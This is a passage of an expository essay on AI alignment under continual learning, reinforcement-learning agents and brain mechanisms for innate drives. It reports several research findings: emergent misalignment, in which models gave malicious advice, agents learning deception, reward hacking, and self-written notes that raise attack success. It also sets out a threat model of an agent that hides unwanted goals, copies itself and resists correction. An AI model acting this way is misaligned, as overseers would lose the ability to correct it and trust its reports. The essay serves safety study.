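| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
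| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| A random fifth of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| The selected fifth | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Some of the improvement comes from training on less data, since training on a random fifth of the data also helped, but selection adds a good deal more. The method increases the compute needed by about half. Its results also varied a lot between stages, and even the selected data left LLaMA-3.1-8B several times less safe than it was at the start. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, hardly helped.

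Developers can prevent most of this damage, at least for refusals in small models, if they control the training and already have a well-behaved model to protect. Replay copies that model's answers, so a brain-like AGI would have to behave well at some point before its developers had anything to replay.

Besides wearing away refusals, later training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. When people asked about unrelated things, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. One plausible explanation is that the training makes the model act more like the kind of character who would write such code. A few saved refusals might not prevent this, because the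 new data changes much more than how the model handles harmful requests.

### How an agent's values could change at work

Developers can remove data that causes emergent misalignment if they know about it in advance. During post-training, they choose the tasks, discard those that reward cheating, and add enough alignment data to keep the model aligned. After release, an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever data its work produces. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a new phase of post-training whose objective is to do well at the assigned work.

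The essay compares such agents to workers who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time, and to salespeople, who often get better at manipulating others. In one of its examples, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The task rewarded some deception, although nobody set out to teach the agent deception as a general skill.

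An agent could also change its values by thinking about them. The essay describes value systematisation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might notice that many of those views concern welfare, become a utilitarian, and then reject some of the views they started with. The result could be more concern for animals, or a willingness to kill everyone to end suffering.

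An AI might not do this, since an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay reports that other researchers expected agents to stop there, but it argues that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worthwhile, and that the habit could spread to higher goals. An agent that is supposed to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't be both, and will have to rank the two goals. Anthropic also says in Claude's constitution that it hopes Claude will reflect on its values until it endorses them.

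Today's chatbots can have such thoughts too, but without lasting memory they disappear when the conversation ends. An agent that keeps its conclusions can build on them the next day. If many copies share one memory, one copy's conclusion can reach all of them. Programmers already run several copies of Claude on one project, all reading the same instruction file.

Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay takes up, thinks that sharing between copies would favour some values over others, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass on its values, unlike one that only wants to finish its task. Influence-seeking values could therefore spread disproportionately even if they rarely arise. There have been early signs of this in chatbots without shared memory, some of which have taken on "spiral personas" and persuaded users to post text that helps other people call up the same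 character.

Continual learning would also weaken protections that developers build in before the alignment pass. Removing dangerous information from the pretraining data helps less if an agent can find it later and remember it. A malicious user could give the agent the information one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than one large file.

The essay supports most of this with analogies and early examples, so it is better evidence that the changes could happen than that they will. According to the essay, these changes are much more dangerous when an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and when it stores what it learns in a form people can't read. A brain-like AGI would have both properties by default.

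### Repeating the alignment training

If later learning gradually weakens the effect of the alignment pass, developers could keep repeating it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests requiring continued character training for agents whose weights change during use, for example a small amount every day before redeployment. This would fit into a cycle like Composer's, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe any character training in it.

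A simple model shows how this might work. Let a be the share of the intended behaviour that an agent still has. Suppose a day's work removes a fraction d of it, and that evening's character training restores a fraction c of whatever is missing. After many days, the level just after training settles at

a = c / (c + d − cd)

If each day's work removes 5 percent of what remains of the agent's trained character, and daily training restores 20 percent of the shortfall, the agent settles at 83 percent. With no further character training, it would be down to about 21 percent after 30 days. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate that frequent training doesn't have to be very strong, as long as it keeps working.

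Byrnes doubts that training with a constitution would keep working, because it depends on pretraining on text in which people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone on the internet who promised honesty had then lied, training a model on a constitution that promised honesty would teach it to lie. As an agent's weights move away from their pretrained state, there is less reason to expect the words of the constitution to produce the right behaviour. In the simple model, c would shrink. If it fell to 1 percent, the agent would settle at about 17 percent.

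Developers could instead use a frozen copy of the original model as a judge. Byrnes thinks this fails in a different way, because powerful training will teach the agent to fool a judge that never changes, while gentle training will eventually be too weak to correct an agent that has drifted far.

A researcher who debated this with Byrnes was more hopeful, arguing that developers could give character training a fixed share of everything the agent learns, so that new experience would never dilute it to nothing. The agent might also help preserve its own values by interpreting its experiences in light of what it already cares about, as people tend to do. The researcher thought it more than 50 percent likely that early and continued character training, together with prompting, would keep such agents nice, but was more nervous about superintelligence.

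The hopeful view seems better supported for modest updates to a language model, since it took few saved examples to preserve refusals. But those experiments lasted only a handful of tasks, while Byrnes is worried about an agent that goes on to invent whole new fields, which no experiment has come close to testing.

Repeating safety training would also have a drawback, because safety training can make a model worse at other things, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data in two stages. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests rose from 45 to 96, but its score for following instructions fell from 64 to 52. When they used gradient projection to protect the model's general abilities, it scored 97 for refusing harmful requests and 64 for following instructions.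 Projection alone made one of the stages take about 60 percent longer, but a developer who repeated the training every day would have good reason to accept the extra time.

### Keeping what an agent learns in text

None of this would be necessary if an agent could learn on the job without changing its weights. The blogger HunterJay argues in the 2026 essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* that written notes could do most of what people want from continual learning. After each task, the agent would write a few short memories that always stay in its context, and longer documentation to look up when needed.

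HunterJay gives a rough calculation for a model with a million-token context window. If each task needs half of the window, and the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then its developers may have a better model, which would inherit the notes and shorten them. The essay also suggests training note-taking by rewarding a model when later copies do well with its notes and penalising it for long notes. HunterJay had not tested this, and thought that models at the time were still poor at writing and using notes.

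If agents stored what they learned after release in notes, every new model would still go through pretraining, an alignment pass and release, in that order. People could also read, correct or delete the notes. If an agent started to behave badly, deleting its notes would restore the model its developers had tested.

Notes can still make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven language models with fixed weights collect notes while doing harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, along with the three most relevant notes. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three tests. On one set of web tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

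The notes described how to complete tasks, such as opening a cupboard and putting an object inside, and included little about when to refuse. Retrieving more of them made the agents worse. To check that longer prompts were not the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks stayed at 38 percent. When agents kept adding notes as they worked, the rates rose early and never returned to their starting levels. Notes about refusing harmful tasks helped but also made agents refuse harmless ones.

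Some of the increase in unsafe responses came from Claude becoming more competent. In 39 percent of the household test cases where notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the change came mainly from notes that fixed the format of Claude's answers, which let it finish tasks it would otherwise have failed. This is still a safety problem, because testing the agent without notes would have missed the unsafe behavior.

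### Whether frozen weights are enough

Byrnes believes that notes can't replace weight updates when an AI has to master a field it has never seen. The thought experiment about a model that first encounters linear algebra in its prompt rests on an argument about depth. A language model passes text through a fixed number of layers, and during one pass information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. The ideas in linear algebra build on one another, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model that learned these ideas in pretraining recognises them almost at once. One that didn't would have to work them out in sequence during the pass, and a long sequence might need more layers than the model has.

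Critics replied that a model can overcome this limit by writing notes, because the top layer's output on one pass becomes input to the bottom layer on the next. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can in principle carry out a million steps in sequence. Byrnes answered that these notes are just more textbook pages, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model in a single pass, its own notes couldn't either.

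Each token a model writes also carries little information from the network's last layers back to its first. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. One critic agreed but thought a model could learn to cope by writing several explanations and trying another when one made no sense. The critic also doubted that automating AI research would need so much new understanding, because models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science.

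In early 2026 Byrnes supported the argument with observations of real models. He wrote that they did best at self-contained tasks and at things people had done many times before, and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the models had not produced useful new concepts. Later results have made part of this out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

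Nobody had solved these problems before. Byrnes had also argued that an earlier success in mathematics depended on the proof checker Lean to check whether the model was right, a tool human mathematicians never needed. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed the next day.

The results don't settle the question about linear algebra. Both problems belong to established fields covered in the models' pretraining data, and solving a famous problem is different from building a new field and then another on top of it. Byrnes could still be right about that kind of open-ended learning. But models can evidently get much further with the concepts they already have than he suggested, so developers may be able to leave weights frozen for a long time without giving up major discoveries.

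AI companies may change a model's weights after release even if they don't need to. Cursor did so for gains of a few percent, long before anyone had shown it was necessary. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might keep their freely learning agents mostly in-house and release frozen snapshots. Developers could test each snapshot before releasing it, but their own staff would be working with an agent that had changed since its last test.

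## Agents trained from random weights: MuZero and DreamerV3

Game-playing agents such as MuZero and DreamerV3 start from random weights and learn all their behaviour through reward. They do not start with the human-like behaviour that a language model gets from pretraining and keeps even if it goes on learning after release. Unlike with such a language model, researchers normally stop training them at some point and use the finished agent. They are far less capable than a brain-like AGI would be, but they show, if only indirectly, how an agent gets its goals without a base model.

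### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic and an actor, which all train at the same time while the agent is playing (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

The agent stores what it sees, what it does and what reward it gets. The world model trains on stretches of this stored experience. One part compresses each image into a short code, and another predicts the next code from the earlier codes and the agent's actions. Further parts use the codes to redraw the image, predict the reward and predict whether the game will continue. Training minimises

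L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1·L_rep

L_pred measures the errors in the redrawn image, the reward and the continuation. L_dyn measures how badly the model predicted the next code. L_rep trains the first part to produce codes that are easier to predict. Its weight is small because a code that left out everything interesting would be very easy to predict.

The actor learns only from imagined futures, and the critic mostly does. Starting from a remembered moment, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this continues for 16 steps. Many rewards come later than that, so the critic estimates the rest. The agent combines the two into a return:

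R_t = r_t + γ((1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1})

Here r is the imagined reward, v is the critic's estimate, γ is the discount factor of 0.997, and λ sets how much the return relies on further imagined steps instead of the critic's estimate. The critic learns to predict R. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions whose return was above the critic's estimate and less likely to repeat those whose return was below it.

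At the start, the agent expects no reward from anything. Random weights in the critic and the reward predictor could produce large imaginary rewards that delayed learning, so Hafner and colleagues set the output weights of both to zero. R − v is then zero everywhere, and the actor presses buttons more or less at random. In the video game *Minecraft*, the first reward might come when the agent happens to collect some wood. The reward predictor then starts to predict reward in similar situations, so imagined futures begin to include reward. The critic assigns a higher value to being near trees, and the actor starts walking towards them. Until the first reward, the agent learns about its world without wanting anything in it.

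### What DreamerV3 can do

The hardest test was to find a diamond in *Minecraft*, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. This requires obtaining 12 items in order, from wood to an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. Twenty minutes is 24,000 steps, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward that far away counts for only about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. A new agent therefore can't work towards the diamond. Instead, it gets a reward for each item, and learns to pursue the next one once it can reliably get those before it.

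All ten of DreamerV3's training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, while the other algorithms that learned from scratch got no further than the iron pickaxe. Each run took nine days on one graphics chip. An earlier agent, VPT, had used 720 chips for nine days, first imitating human players and then improving through reinforcement learning. But DreamerV3 had an easier task than VPT, because it could craft an item with a single command and break blocks faster than the normal game allows. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 solved the diamond task only occasionally, and suggests that it lacked long-term memory.

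With the same settings, DreamerV3 also learned more than 150 other tasks, including playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. Larger versions scored higher and needed less experience.

To find out where this ability came from, Hafner and colleagues stopped different errors from shaping the world model's codes. Performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct images, and much less on predicting reward and value. Even in an agent built by reinforcement learning, most of the knowledge can come from self-supervised learning, while the reward function determines what the agent uses it for. It is therefore plausible that an agent could learn about the world first and be given goals later. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents a successor, Dreamer 4, that got diamonds after learning only from recorded data.

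MuZero's world model learns much less about the world than DreamerV3's. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only the reward, the value of a position and the best next action, without having to reconstruct the board. Before each move, MuZero searches through imagined continuations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari games, and the actor learns to pick the moves that the search favoured. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched the superhuman AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly beat it at Go, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari games. But nothing in its training rewards it for representing things that don't affect the score. If a developer later wanted MuZero to care about one of those things, the network might not represent it at all, while DreamerV3 would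 at least have learned to represent it.

### Why a mild adjustment has nothing to work on

RLHF can make a language model kinder because the base model already produces kind responses some of the time. A new DreamerV3 agent presses buttons at random, so it has no considerate way of playing for developers to favour over a ruthless one. If there are ten buttons and a useful action takes a particular sequence of 50 presses, the agent has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing that sequence. This is the same as Byrnes's made-up figure for the chance of an untrained network producing a difficult proof.

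Keeping such an agent close to its starting point would keep it random. If the starting policy π₀ gives each of N actions the same probability, the KL divergence from it is

KL(π‖π₀) = log N − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. Penalising distance from this starting policy is therefore the same as rewarding unpredictability. DreamerV3 adds a small reward for unpredictability, with a weight of 0.0003, to keep the agent exploring. It scales returns to lie roughly between 0 and 1. Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, an action that raises the return by 0.01 becomes more likely, with its odds multiplied by exp(0.01/0.0003), or about 3 × 10¹⁴. With a weight of 0.1, the odds would rise by only about 10 percent, and the agent would keep pressing buttons almost at random.

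In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that an agent that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning could not gain any if developers kept the optimisation as mild as they do for language models. Strong reinforcement learning against a reward model tends to make a language model dumber, so developers use a KL penalty to protect the abilities that came from pretraining.

Byrnes also considers whether developers could use a network trained on human judgements, as in RLHF, as the agent's whole reward function. He answers that strong optimisation will find cases the network judges wrongly. When this happens with a language model, it prints harmless nonsense, but a powerful agent would competently pursue the mistaken goal. His argument assumes reinforcement learning algorithms far better than today's, which he says do well at chess and Pac-Man but fail in many other settings.

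A KL penalty would make sense once the agent was competent, because it would have a policy worth staying close to. But by then the reward function would already have shaped the agent's goals.

### When the reward function is wrong

Mistakes in the reward function matter more when an agent has no human behaviour to fall back on. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes writes that specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when the reward function rewards behaviour contrary to what the programmer intended. Composer's deliberate invalid tool calls were an example in a language model.

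In a well-known older case, an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* got points for hitting green blocks. The programmers wanted it to race, but it learned to spin in circles hitting the blocks while its boat was on fire.

An example with made-up numbers shows why an agent would learn to circle. Suppose each block is worth 1 point. A boat that races hits a block every 15 steps and finishes after 300 steps, while a boat that circles hits one every 10 steps indefinitely. With DreamerV3's discount factor, racing is worth about 13 points and circling about 33. The critic correctly assigns circling a higher value, because the error is in the reward function. If the programmers add 100 points for crossing the finish line, racing becomes worth about 53, and the agent should learn to race.

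Byrnes suggests similar fixes, such as rewarding the boat for passing waypoints or removing the green blocks. Developers train the agent, watch what it does, turn it off if they don't like its behavior, change the reward function or the environment, and train it again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and thinks it explains how researchers get impressive results from reinforcement learning even though specification gaming has no general solution yet.

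### Why correction might stop working

Byrnes expects this loop to fail once agents can plan well enough in the real world. Suppose an agent has a goal its programmers didn't intend, and knows that they will shut it down or edit it if they notice. Their intervention would be an obstacle to its goal, and a good planner prepares for obstacles. The agent might therefore behave well while the programmers are watching, gather resources, and copy itself to computers they don't control.

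People already act against their own reward functions in a small way. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, because they have learned to value staying sober even though their innate reward function rewards drinking. This is usually good for a person, but an agent that changed its own rewards to protect its learned values could block the change its programmers were trying to make.

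If Byrnes is right, a long record of successful corrections is weak evidence that the next one will work. Developers would keep getting better demonstrations and bigger profits until agents reached some level of ability, and then the danger would rise sharply. Experiments on MuZero and DreamerV3 can't test this. DreamerV3 predicts 16 steps of a game that contains no programmers, so it can't represent being retrained, let alone avoid it.

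By this argument, developers might have time to correct an agent's goals while it is still too weak to plan around their corrections. That would help most if the goals then stayed the same, but an agent that never stops learning could acquire a new unwanted goal once it is capable of hiding one.

Language models provide some indirect evidence. In a comment under the same essay, Byrnes predicted that the loop would keep working for models like OpenAI's o3, and that companies would fix o3's dishonesty very soon without new ideas. That now looks too optimistic, given the cover-ups by Claude and other AI systems that Lindsey mentions. Developers can still retrain these models, so the loop hasn't failed in the way Byrnes fears, but concealment makes it harder to tell when they need correcting.

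### Agents that would never stop learning

MuZero and DreamerV3 still have a final stage after training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for a million steps and then tested the finished agent, giving it up to 10 seconds per move in Go instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds it had in training. DreamerV3's *Minecraft* runs were limited to 100 million steps. In both cases, developers could examine the finished agent before anyone used it, and the agent would not change afterward.

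Some researchers want to remove this stage too. Byrnes's essay is a reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. They propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward function as the agent learns, which would build a version of the correction loop into the agent. Silver helped create MuZero, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. Both now run companies that pursue this approach.

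Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and later hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that it will use Google's cloud to build what it calls "superlearners". Public news about the company up to September 2026 was mostly about money, chips and staff, so it is hard to tell how far its research has got.

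Sutton left another start-up in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. He says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that "all learning is continual", and he finds it strange that the field needs a special term for it. He and Javed argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as that changes.

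Their planned design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving plus a condition for stopping, such as walking until one reaches the door. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes an agent that repeatedly picks a feature of its world, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns what the option leads to, and uses that knowledge to plan. It could then plan a trip in terms of flights and cities instead of muscle movements. Every part of the agent would keep learning. Because it invents its own subtasks, the agent would also develop many aims that no programmer had written down, although reward would still determine which were useful to it.

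The first obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. DreamerV3 reduces it by training on stored experience, but Oak Lab wants to learn from each moment once, without storing it. Sutton's proposed cure has two parts. The first gives each weight its own learning rate:

w_i ← w_i − α_i·g_i

Here g_i is the gradient for weight w_i, and the agent learns the rate α_i as well as the weight. Most rates would be tiny, so a new experience would change only the few weights relevant to it. In the simple critic from the first section, a learning rate of 0.0001 would preserve about 90 percent of an estimate after 1,000 updates. The second part, called continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety the network started with.

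This might also make an agent's early values last longer, but the algorithm would set the rates to improve learning, so developers couldn't count on it to protect the values they cared about.

A system that never stops learning can still be pretrained. Javed says in the podcast that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and objects only to stopping the learning afterwards. He thinks the new methods could train a language model, though it would have to start from scratch because the learning rates take time to learn. Such a model could keep its human-like behaviour, at least at first. Sutton expects people to copy experienced agents instead of training new ones, so each copy would inherit its predecessor's goals and knowledge.

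Progress so far is modest. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Oak Lab's first research post, which presents a method for learning separate rates in a neural network. In the lab's tests, the method found the real pattern in noisy data, while standard training fit the noise. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware but could be feasible in five to ten years.

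MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, which contradicts another of Sutton's claims in the podcast, that the field has no examples of an agent doing this. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent yet does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is better supported. MuZero plans one move at a time, and DreamerV3 also imagines the future in single steps.

Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years, but the full design will take longer. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton admitted at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that nobody can build OaK yet, and said that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

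## How brains attach innate drives to concepts learned later

DreamerV3's programmers could reward it for getting a diamond in *Minecraft* by having the reward code read the game's list of items each player is carrying. No such list records whether a person is honest or has been harmed. A brain-like AGI would also need its reward function from the start, before it had learned what honesty and harm are. Animals' innate drives likewise evolved before any individual learned anything, yet people come to care about their friends, their reputations and the truth.

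### What a reward function can refer to

At the start of training, a programmer can compute a reward only from what the machine can already measure:

r = f(o)

Here o stands for camera images, sounds, battery charge and other readings, and f may include hand-built detectors, such as one that responds to fast movement. What the programmer would like to write is

r = g(c), where c = h(o; θ)

The world model h, with weights θ, turns the readings into c, the agent's picture of the situation. Some pattern of numbers in c may eventually mean "this person is lying". To write g, the programmer would have to know which pattern, but that depends on θ. The weights are random when the programmer writes the code, and they keep changing in an agent that never stops learning.

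The patterns in a learned world model come without labels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes gives the example "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The symbol grounding problem is how to connect such internal symbols to the things they stand for.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to genes in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Genes can wire a circuit to the nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina, because those cells grow in predictable places, so a hardwired detector for cute faces is possible. But each person learns the concept of death, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will store it. Turner therefore doubts that genes directly make people afraid of death, or build circuits that detect when someone is thinking about family, status or cheating on a partner.

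Turner argues that genes can't rely on a concept being in roughly the same place in every brain, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, so that circuit can't be what makes them care about other people. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other way at under 4 percent, then raised it to 8 percent and later lowered it to 3.

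On this view, human values develop from fairly simple innate circuits that influence learning indirectly. Turner considers this enormously important for AI alignment because developers might be able to use similar methods.

### How a chick finds its mother

Filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to recognise its mother and follow her, is a well-studied case of such indirect influence. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers show a chick either a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside, and later let it choose between them. The chick's preference score is the percentage of its approach activity that it directs at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means it approached only the familiar one. Fifteen minutes with one object is enough to produce a preference that lasts at least two days.

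Chicks will follow a box, but they seem to have some innate idea of a mother, because chicks that have never seen a hen or a box prefer a stuffed jungle fowl. The preference doesn't appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator, though the mild stress of being picked up and put in a running wheel is enough to bring it out. It is also very broad, since chicks approach a stuffed duck as readily as a stuffed fowl, and even approach a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

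Johnson and Horn found in 1988 that a hen's head on its own attracted chicks as much as a whole bird, in experiments summarised by Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. Chicks were still attracted to a hen with its parts in the wrong places, but they lost interest when the researchers cut up a hen's pelt and pasted the pieces onto a box in random order. Movement also matters. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* describes chicks from dark incubators that preferred moving dots tracing an animal's walk, even a cat's.

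This preference is imprecise, so chicks have to learn to recognise a particular animal. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, they can tell it from another with similar plumage. If researchers first remove a small region of the forebrain called the IMM, chicks can't make this distinction, and they don't imprint on boxes either. The unlearned preference seems to depend on something else, because according to Rosa Salva and colleagues, no forebrain damage tried by 2011 had abolished it. So the chick has a crude detector that draws it towards anything resembling an animal, and a separate learning system that memorises the particular one it encounters.

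The detector can also correct some early mistakes. Chicks that first imprinted on a red box shifted their preference towards a stuffed hen after spending time with it, but chicks that spent time with the hen first did not shift towards the box.

### Newborn babies and faces

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that human babies learn about faces in a similar way. They called the innate part Conspec and the learning part Conlern. Conspec responds to little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background, and turns the baby's attention towards anything that matches this pattern. Conlern then learns what particular faces look like. In the same year, Johnson and colleagues reported that newborns preferred a schematic face to the same features rearranged.

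Rosa Salva and colleagues later gave babies and chicks the same test. They paired a photograph of a woman's face with a scrambled version that had the same colours and mixture of fine and coarse detail. Thirteen newborns spent 78 percent of their looking time on the face. Of 40 chicks, 29 went to the face first, and on average the chicks spent 71 percent of their time in the side areas near it.

The babies were one to five days old, so they could already have learned something about faces. The chicks had no chance to, because the researchers kept every face out of their sight, including their own. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, reports that babies show the bias within minutes of birth and that newly hatched tortoises have it too.

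Researchers still disagree about whether newborns' innate preference is specifically for faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes a rival theory in which newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in the upper half, which includes faces because they have two eyes above one mouth. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns prefer such top-heavy shapes, but by three months they prefer only faces. Both theories are consistent with a crude innate cue that gives way to a learned concept, and the cue would be even cruder if the rival theory is right.

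These experiments give stronger evidence for the detector and the later learning than for the connection between them. Conspec, the detector, may only get the baby to look at faces often enough to learn about them. To make the baby care about people, its signal would also have to attach a drive to what the baby has learned.

### From a spider detector to the idea of a spider

Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to illustrate his proposed mechanism. The mechanism begins with a detector in the brainstem that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, such as something small skittering across the floor. The detector will miss an unusual-looking spider that keeps still, and it will respond to centipedes. When it fires, it triggers an innate reaction, including a jolt of arousal and an involuntary turn of the eyes and attention towards the cause.

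Meanwhile the cortex learns to recognise things, and one of its patterns comes to stand for spiders. Another learned part, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, receives many of these patterns and learns to predict the brainstem's reaction. A very simple version would compute

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if that pattern is active and 0 if it isn't, and each w is a weight. After every event, the weights change by the rule

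w_i ← w_i + α(d − p)x_i

where d is 1 if the detector fired and 0 if it didn't. This works like the critic's learning rule, with the detector's signal in place of the reward.

Suppose the weights start at zero, α is 0.2, and a child meets ten spiders in ten different places. Each time, one pattern is active for spiders and another for the place. The spider weight rises to 0.2, then to 0.36, and reaches 0.89 after the tenth meeting. No place's weight rises above 0.2, and each later visit without a spider reduces that place's weight by a fifth. The predictor now responds to the concept of a spider, although no gene specified where in the cortex that concept would be.

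The predictor can then trigger the reaction without the detector. Someone who is told there is a spider behind her feels the jolt before she sees anything. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates this predictor only while a person is paying attention to what is in view, so thinking about spiders when none is there doesn't erase the fear.

In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes reports a critic's objection that the predictor should attach fear to everything the person was aware of, including the fabric she was wearing. Byrnes answers that attention moves about ten times a second and that the involuntary turn towards the spider pushes out most other thoughts. Without that turn, someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared might become nervous about Taylor Swift. Repetition would also help, as in the example with ten places, but it can't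 explain a fear learned from a single encounter.

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure how the same parts produce social instincts. A commenter on Turner's essay describes a competing account of spider fear from newer research, in which people innately only notice shapes like spiders and snakes, which gives them more chances to learn the fear from a bad experience.

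In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches a mechanism for imprinting in geese, in which a predictor learns what "mother" looks like during a critical period and then permanently stops updating. The sketch fits the chicks only loosely, since some of them switched from a box to a hen. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, Byrnes calls the sketch speculation and admits to having mostly not looked into the imprinting literature.

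Crude cues can also teach concepts in stages. A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, described in Asterisk, starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The model labels the likely mover as a hand. Once it can recognise hands, it learns to tell where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at hands. The model is a better guide to what a programmer could build than the spider story because somebody has already programmed it, though it only covers visual learning and doesn't include motivation.

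Some of Turner's critics think the genome solves the problem through mechanisms like these. One calls the general solution "proxy matching". An innate circuit roughly identifies the right learned concept early on, and that concept later takes over the circuit's role. Another argues that brains evolved on top of older systems for regulating the body, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting those systems' signals, so thinking about a dangerous man with a weapon activates the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. He could not think of any crude signal that would reliably identify "someone is cheating me".

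Much of this dispute is about what counts as access. Both sides accept that genes can use signals from the senses, but neither has shown how reliably this produces an abstract value such as fairness.

### The evidence for two subsystems

Byrnes places the detectors in the brain's Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He places the predictors and the world model in the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. One of the predictors is the critic, which gives each thought a value that Byrnes calls its valence. Other predictors might predict goosebumps or tears, and according to Asterisk, there could be hundreds or thousands of predictors.

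This division would explain why brains process sensory information twice. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* argues that genes could not attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will represent such a shape, or whether any will. The mouse therefore needs a separate, innate detector in the brainstem. Primates also have two visual systems, one in the cortex and one below it (Soares, Maior et al., 2017, *Fast Detector/First Responder*).

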